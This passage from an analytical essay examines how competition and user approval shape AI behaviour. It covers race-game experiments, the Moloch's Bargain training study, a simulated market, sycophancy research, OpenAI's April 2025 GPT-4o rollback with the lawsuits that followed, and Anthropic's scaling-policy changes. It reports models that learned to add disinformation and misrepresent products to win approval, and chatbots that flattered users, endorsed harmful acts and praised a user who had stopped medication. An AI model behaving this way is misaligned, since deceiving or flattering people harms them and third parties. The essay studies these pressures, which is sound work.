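Competition between AI developers mostly does not meet the conditions of these experiments. AI companies can copy each other and hire each other's engineers. When a company fails, its staff and code often end up at its rivals, whereas Muir removed rejected families from the breeding stock altogether. There are also far fewer frontier developers than there were wells of bacteria, and turnover is slower. Francois and colleagues note, however, that firms close much more often than the tribal groups of Papua New Guinea. An earlier study found that selection among those groups would take centuries.

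Muir also chose a measure that included the harm hens did to each other, because hens that were killed stopped laying eggs. Harm to outsiders does not reduce an AI company's revenue unless a law, a boycott or a lawsuit makes it do so.

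## Experiments on competition and user approval with people and language models

AI developers respond to rivals who may overtake them and to users who may leave, but nobody in the industry selects whole groups as Muir did with his hens. Recent experiments have reproduced the pressure from rivals and users on a small scale, some with human players and others with language models. A few have also let groups of AI agents compete with other groups.

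### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the theoretical AI race into a game for two strangers, each playing a company. Each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

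Players also earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe development. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. But at the end of the game, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

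For a game of nine rounds, these rules give the following expected earnings:

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player, if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each player, if both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| A player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A half-step lead is enough to win, so a single Unsafe choice can win the whole prize at little risk, even in the 90% version. But if both players always choose Unsafe, they are much worse off than two Safe players in the 60% and 90% versions. In the 10% version they are slightly better off, so the players face no dilemma.

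The main analysis covers 338 participants. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses. They predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that players' taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions.

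The share was 64% in the 10% version, which the researchers added after seeing how people played the other two. However, 69% of the players in that version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. In regressions that control for nationality and other traits, the differences between versions are not statistically significant.

When the researchers explored what else might explain the choices, the clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simpler regressions, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by a factor of about 2.3, enough to turn a 50% chance into a 70% chance. The registered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, showed a weaker link that narrowly missed statistical significance, so some of the pattern may come from pairs that settled into Unsafe play early.

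The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this estimate is significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate has the opposite sign, and in the simpler regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

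This game isolates the pressure that one developer puts on another. No player copied a more successful one or dropped out after failing, so a switch to Unsafe would count as transmission change in the Price equation. Each pair also played separately, so two players who stayed Safe could not win customers from a reckless pair. The experiment therefore did not test whether competition between groups of developers would have restrained the players.

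### Training a model on what an audience chooses

Developers also have to please the people who use their products. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters.

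El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two messages about the same item, the characters vote, and the researchers train the model to produce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages. Unlike votes, these comments can show which parts of the winning message worked.

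The experiments measure success by excess win rate, the number of percentage points by which a trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeds 50%. After text feedback, Qwen's excess was 7.5 points on social media, 3.0 in elections and 0.5 in sales. Llama's was 2.4, 4.9 and 5.9, respectively. Rejection fine-tuning produced somewhat smaller gains on average.

El and Zou measured misconduct by asking another model, GPT-4o, a yes-or-no question about each message. They counted a pitch as misrepresentation if it involved conduct that would probably be unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. "Disinformation" meant adding any number not in the source. In one example, the news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged for each question, before training and after text feedback.

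| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

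Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest relative increase, 189%, was in Qwen's social media disinformation, which went from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Some other large percentages reflect changes in very few messages. For example, Llama's encouragement of unsafe acts rose by 40%, which is about four more posts. Llama's social media disinformation fell by 29% even though its posts became more popular.

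The link between success and misconduct is also weaker than the paper's summary implies. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation by 57% but its excess win rate in sales by only 0.08 points. For elections, the summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain in votes comes from Llama after text feedback and the rise in disinformation from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning.

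El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies. The gains in appeal persisted. On average, misrepresentation and populist language rose again, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

They also asked real people to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. The 925 choices came from only 38 people, so the statistical test, which treats each choice as independent, overstates the certainty of the result. The experiment also measured only the descriptions' appeal, not whether people preferred the misleading ones in particular or would have punished a seller once the product arrived.

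This experiment isolates the effect of audience approval on a single model's output. Messages competed, and training then altered the model that wrote them. No seller gained or lost market share, although El and Zou call the process market competition. The only restraint from another level was accidental. OpenAI's system let El and Zou train GPT-4o-mini on the sales and social media tasks but rejected the election task under its rules on political content.

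### What a market for cheap answers selects

Selection can also change a trait that nobody pays for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each agent receives. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

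Every agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for each answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote the initial average of about 310 tokens lost about 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round.

After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second. Agents make fewer mistakes when they write out their working, but doing so uses more tokens, so charging for tokens also lowered accuracy. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents did not know the payment rules or receive any feedback, so they were not leaving out their working as a strategy.

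Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may have favoured careful prompts. If so, selection caused only part of the rise to 94% in the first market, and its effect in the second was larger than the fall to 10% implies.

Unlike El and Zou's training, this process meets all of Lewontin's conditions for selection, but it operates at only one level. The second market had no firms that could lose customers by selling wrong answers, and its buyers paid for any answer. Real customers who check their answers would restore some of the pressure against wrong ones, but many cannot or do not check.

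### Why users return to a chatbot that flatters them

Personal advice is one of the hardest products for a user to check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to flatter and agree with its users, in personal advice. They first compared people with 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that have since been replaced.

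Overall, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, a figure that seems to be in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero. The models sided with the author in 51% of cases. In a third set, which described harmful conduct such as forging a signature, the models endorsed 47% of the actions.

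Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants tested how affirming replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the Reddit community had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

| Effect of flattering replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts, live chat |
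|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system instead of a person lowered their trust in it, but flattery affected their judgement of the dispute just as much. A warmer or more neutral tone made no significant difference to that judgement.

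The experiments cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The result is clearer for the imagined disputes, where outside judges had agreed that the person was in the wrong.

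Users can choose against their own interests here because they judge a reply as soon as they read it, but feel the effects of a damaged friendship only later. They also cannot easily see what a reply leaves out. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, yet participants frequently called the flattering chatbot objective or fair. There is also an externality, because the other person in the dispute may never get an apology and has no part in choosing the chatbot.

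Even a modest preference could have a large effect if it lasted. Suppose use of a flattering version grew 13% more each month than use of a critical one, in line with what participants said about returning. If both started with equal use, the flattering version would have 77% of the total after ten months. This is only an illustration, because Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single session, not whether people came back.

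The comparison isolates the pressure that user choice puts on versions of a model. The same preference could also lead users to leave a candid developer for a flattering one. Selection within developers and selection between them would then both favour flattery, and the conflict would be with the interests of users and the people around them. Managers can still step in, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, but Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do so.

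### Groups of AI agents that compete

The experiments above apply pressure at one level. Others test whether AI agents cooperate more when their group has rivals. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) put six agents in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one condition, each agent played every other and tried to get the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. A third condition combined the two, with agents playing both teammates and opponents and pursuing both a personal and a team score.

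| Share of choices that were cooperative | Repeated play only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Cooperation was highest in the combined condition for two of the three models, mainly because teammates cooperated with each other. The instructions explain much of this. Two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so an agent following an instruction to raise its team's score should cooperate with teammates. Agents also cooperated more in first rounds, when they did not know whom they were facing. This was a reasonable gamble, since two of each agent's five opponents were teammates. No team grew, shrank or was copied, so the experiment tested a change of goals and not selection between groups.

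*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying selection. In its game, six agents start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool, which has to reach 120. If it falls short, there is a fixed risk that all six agents lose what they have kept. When all six ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each almost always contributed exactly 20 units in total, an equal share of the target. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in every round except the last, when it contributed nothing.

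Suppose one such Qwen agent is in a group with five agents that pay their full share, and the risk of loss is 90%. The pool reaches 118 and misses its target. The Qwen agent has kept 22 units and the others 20 each, so their expected earnings are 2.2 and 2.0. In a group where everyone pays a full share, each agent keeps 20 for certain. The Qwen agent therefore earns more on average than the others in its group, but far less than agents in a group that meets its target.

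The researchers used average earnings from real games to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. When the whole population sat at one table, selection favoured Qwen. The resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games at 90% risk, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed new tables at random, selection favoured Gemini at 50% and 90% risk. At 10% risk, where failure costs little, it favoured Qwen in both population setups.

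Chuang and colleagues saw the same reversal in bacteria. Here, though, no agent actually copied another, so the evidence combines recorded behaviour with a calculation. The result also depends on which models are in the population and how strongly agents respond to differences in earnings.

Group size also affects whether cooperation survives. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) applied cultural evolution, in which successful strategies spread, to strategies that language models had produced for three social dilemmas. With groups of four, group selection partly rescued cooperation in the games about a public good and a shared resource, but not in the game about a shared risk. With groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games and average welfare collapsed. As with the wells of bacteria, large groups that form at random differ less from each other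 than small ones do, so selection between them is weaker.

*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, appears to be the most direct test. According to Huynh and colleagues, prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. Competition between groups can therefore maintain cooperation among language model agents, at least where researchers build the groups and decide how they reproduce.

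### Combinations that remain untested

None of these experiments treats AI developers as competing groups of model versions and measures selection both within and between those groups. Researchers could extend Pilgrim and colleagues' market to do this. Several simulated firms would each run 20 agents and replace the ones that cost the most, while customers moved between firms based on how accurately each firm's agents answered. Researchers would know every agent's growth and ancestry, so they could calculate each term of the Price equation. They could also vary how much the firms differed at the start.

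The race game could also include rival groups. A pair of developers could be rewarded according to how they did against another pair, as in the Paris experiment by Francois and colleagues. Giving the prize to the pair with fewer setbacks might encourage both members to choose Safe. But if the prize went to the pair that advanced furthest, as it might in a race between countries, competition between groups would add to the pressure to choose Unsafe.

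Players who act unsafely in the existing game risk only their own earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that many real safety failures harm other people. If each setback also reduced a donation to charity, researchers could test how players treat outsiders and whether rivalry between groups improves or worsens that treatment.

Evidence is missing on how flattery affects what people do over a longer period. A developer could randomly assign users to a flattering or a candid version for several months and record how much they use it, whether they move to a competitor and how their disputes turn out. Comparing use of the two versions would measure selection within the developer, but measuring selection between developers would require similar data from its rivals.

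## What happened when users preferred a flattering ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI ran a short comparison of this kind on real users. It gave some of them a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and those users liked it and came back to it more often. OpenAI released the version to everyone, discovered that it flattered people excessively, and withdrew it within days. Most of the public record comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

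### From many candidates to one

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many slightly different versions of GPT-4o for the April update, and OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so flattering users did not count against a version. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

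OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A return rate is close to a direct measure of a version's fitness, meaning its growth in use. Neither account gives the size of HH's advantage.

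The last check was an informal one by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Managers weighed this impression against good test results and satisfied users, and chose to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints started right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists a more worrying report, in which ChatGPT praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April,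 which took about a day.

| Step | What decided the outcome | What happened to flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Several reward signals, including users' ratings | Increased |
| First cut | Tests of intelligence and safety | Nobody measured it |
| A/B test | Which version users preferred and returned to | Probably helped HH win |
| Hands-on review | Model Behavior's judgement | Staff objected, but managers overruled them |
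| General release | Public complaints and OpenAI's monitoring | HH withdrawn within days |

HH went from a small test group to all of ChatGPT's default traffic in two days, and was then withdrawn in about one. Changes that large would have taken months through user choice alone, as in the earlier illustration based on Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In April 2025, users' preferences had their effect mainly through managers, who acted on the preference of a small sample and applied it to everyone at once. This was selection within a developer, similar to a dog breeder choosing a litter.

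### How users' approval got into the training

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

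An example with invented numbers shows how a signal can lose influence without changing. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from user ratings gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total score, the candid answer wins 0.725 to 0.60. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins 0.70 to 0.65. The primary signal favors the candid answer by 0.3 in both cases.

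The result flips when user ratings reach about 43% of the total. Two changes that each added 25 percentage points to the weight of user ratings would therefore look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but would make the model flattering when combined. OpenAI describes something similar in its update, which also included changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, and in which each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment and has not published the actual weights.

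The A/B test relied on user approval again, comparing versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used each version. If people tend to reward flattery when they rate answers, a test that relies on their ratings will not catch a model that learned to flatter from the same kind of ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* adds that GPT-4o's updates drew on millions of comparisons in which users chose between slightly different answers.

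In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually notice that bad advice has hurt them. It would do less for someone who stays happily dependent on a chatbot for months, and nothing for the other person in a user's quarrel, because that person's satisfaction isn't measured.

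### The version that stayed

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described its behaviour as more balanced. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI did not want to return to an even earlier version because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it.

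Biologists say a gene "hitchhikes" when it spreads because it sits close to another gene that selection favours, even if it does nothing useful itself. GG's flattery similarly stayed in use because it came with better coding, and OpenAI could not quickly separate the two.

The restored version of GPT-4o probably mattered more than HH, because it remained the default until August, whereas HH was the default for about four days. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in April, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH came out. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some of the people might have had one anyway. They do suggest that public mockery is a poor guide to which version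 does the most harm, because it got rid of the comically flattering HH but left a moderately flattering model in place for months.

### A safer model that some users found cold

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. That October, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

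OpenAI had planned to shut GPT-4o down when GPT-5 came out. Some users said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Within days of the protests, Altman agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying customers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. GPT-4o had become much like the charming chatbot that Hendrycks gives as an example of a "selfish" AI system, because customers' complaints kept it available without it needing a plan for its own survival.

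In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in a linked memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Reaching it did not require flattery, since better answers or a lower price can also attract users. That month, OpenAI updated the model to recognise distressed users more reliably, but it also let customers choose a "friendly" personality and announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

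OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, again despite protests. Silberling (2026) noted in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily use in the hundreds of millions, which would mean hundreds of thousands of people still chose GPT-4o. The percentage also understates the model's appeal, because people on the free plan could no longer select it.

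Some admirers of GPT-4o tried to rebuild it at home by training a substitute on its output. OpenAI took the demand for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A trait can therefore outlast the model version that had it. However, a model can be warm without being sycophantic, and Cheng and colleagues were able to vary the two traits separately.

### Users' taste or the company's targets

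On one reading, users selected a trait that OpenAI did not want. OpenAI had already told models in its Model Spec not to be sycophantic, and it withdrew HH despite some damage to its reputation. It later replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, and users resisted. The A/B test alone cannot prove that people liked HH for its flattery, because the candidates differed in many other ways, but Cheng and colleagues' results make that explanation plausible.

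On the other reading, the company selected HH according to its growth targets. Managers, not the users in the A/B test, decided to release HH to everyone, and they used a measure they had chosen. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Turley remembers this as controversial, since researchers there had cared about what a model could do, not how many people came back to it. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure. The company had also hired thousands of people, many from technology firms that try to keep users on their screens, and it needed billions of dollars from investors. Its spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people may also return to a product because they depend on it, and return rates can't be used to tell the difference.

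The interpretation depends heavily on what managers knew, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some testers felt the model was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal review. But if managers had read it, they knowingly accepted flattery in exchange for better numbers, which makes the first reading much weaker.

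HH would probably have lost the A/B test if users had disliked flattery. A veto for Model Behavior would also have stopped it, whatever users liked. Users' taste and the company's decision rule were therefore both necessary for HH's release, but OpenAI controlled only the rule, and its main remedy was to change it. The company promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Such a veto over popular model versions would resemble the policing of cells that Michod described. The second reading therefore explains more of what happened in April, but the first is needed to explain why the pressure came back after GPT-5.

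Neither reading is a conflict between levels of selection as defined here. Model Behavior and the product team disagreed about which version to keep, but a disagreement between teams is not selection between them. For a conflict between levels, flattering versions would have to gain share within OpenAI while causing OpenAI to lose share to other developers. No public figures show that users left for more candid competitors. Turley's message suggests the opposite, that the less flattering GPT-5 put OpenAI at a disadvantage against rivals. This is weak evidence, because it is one manager's view and the competition may have had more to do with the capabilities of other companies' models. If he was right, selection at both levels favoured flattery, against the interests of some users and the company's own rules.

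### A product that sold attachment

Unlike ChatGPT, the app Replika was made solely to provide AI companions. In 2020 it ran on OpenAI's technology, and its use boomed during the pandemic. Many users fell in love with their companions. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Staff at OpenAI argued over whether to allow such uses, the two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

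Attachment was part of what Replika sold, so its spread there did not conflict with the developer's intentions. ChatGPT began as a general assistant and moved towards companionship while its makers were measuring how often people returned. The similarity is suggestive, but a comparison with HH's return rate would require a measurement of how much a more affectionate Replika raised use, and the history of Replika includes none.

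The closest measurements come from late 2024, when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used it most. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may use chatbots more. But it does undermine the idea that high usage is a sign of a product being good for people. A company that ranks model versions by how much people use them may rank some highly because of heavy use by the people who are doing worst.

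### What the lawsuits could change

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). By early 2026, a San Francisco judge had coordinated 13 such cases, the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Families were still pursuing their claims there in early December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

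Some plaintiffs go further than either reading. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over the suicide of Alice Carrier, alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic to keep users hooked. Florida's attorney general similarly claimed in June 2026 that the company built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to maximise engagement and subscriptions, as Shanley reported in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. Neither public account of the April update supports a deliberate plan to flatter. A company that keeps whichever version brings people back will tend to get flattery even if nobody asked for it. Whether the law should treat that more leniently than a deliberate plan is a separate question, particularly once staff have warned about the result.

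Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, for calling its products safe when they were not. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to raise engagement. OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them. If the states won on deception alone, OpenAI could comply by claiming less about safety, and flattering versions would still win its A/B tests. Damages for the harm itself would give the company a reason to count that harm when it chooses between versions.

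A settlement could also require changes to the product. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement did not bind Meta's competitors, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures, according to the Associated Press article *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A company that must meet such requirements has good reason to want its rivals to meet them too. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general had written to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI together, asking all five for the same safeguards.

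### What one case can establish

The episode shows that a trait can pass a developer's review and reach hundreds of millions of people because test users liked it, even if the developer's written rules forbid it. The evidence for this is strong because OpenAI admitted it against its own interest and employees independently told reporters the same thing. The motives are less certain because OpenAI wrote its account during a public embarrassment, and some of the newspaper's sources spoke with the company's approval and others only anonymously.

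One case is little evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and Altman complained of sycophancy in only the last couple. But the public knows about this episode only because HH flattered users so crudely that they made fun of it. A version that flattered more skilfully might have won the same A/B test and stayed, and Georgetown Law cites experts who worry about this. Reviewers may also have quietly rejected other flattering candidates, which would make OpenAI's process look better than it does from HH alone.

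The return rates of HH, GG and the rejected candidates, and the sycophancy scores that OpenAI could now calculate for each, would settle much of this. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents that include related material on how it maintains user engagement, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

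## What company records show about safety costs borne by one developer

Flattery made people use ChatGPT more, but many safety measures cost a developer money or lose it customers. Developers' policies, release notes and sales give some idea of how large these losses are, although most of the evidence comes from the companies.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until February 2026, listed capability thresholds and the safeguards each required. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. If a model reached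 this threshold during training before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause the training.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's existing protections against chemical and biological weapons stay in place whatever rivals do, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the more ambitious industry-wide safeguards "unilaterally".

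| | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever a model needs stronger security that is not ready | When it clearly leads with a highly capable model, or when all rivals with such models have strong safeguards and it does not |
| If a rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
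| If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks | No special procedure | Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report |

"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's announcement (2026) also says that the company's tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act, and that governments had turned their attention to competitiveness. It adds that no single company could provide some of the planned safeguards, such as protecting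 a model's weights from the most capable states.

This closely resembles selection between developers, in which careful companies fall behind until only careless ones matter. But Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because it expected to fall behind, not because it already had, so the change counts as transmission change in the Price equation.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an Anthropic employee who led the rewriting, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. The 2025 policy partly supports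 both accounts. It allowed an exception to its commitments, but only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic replaced the policy rather than using this exception, and the new policy requires delay only in special cases.

Anthropic still showed restraint after its promise ended. According to the version history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), the company clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In the policy's July version, it added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover. On 30 November, it delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident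 prompted the decision. A company can therefore hold back without having promised to, but rivals and the public cannot count on such restraint in advance, which makes it harder for a rival to hold back in return.

### Clauses about rivals

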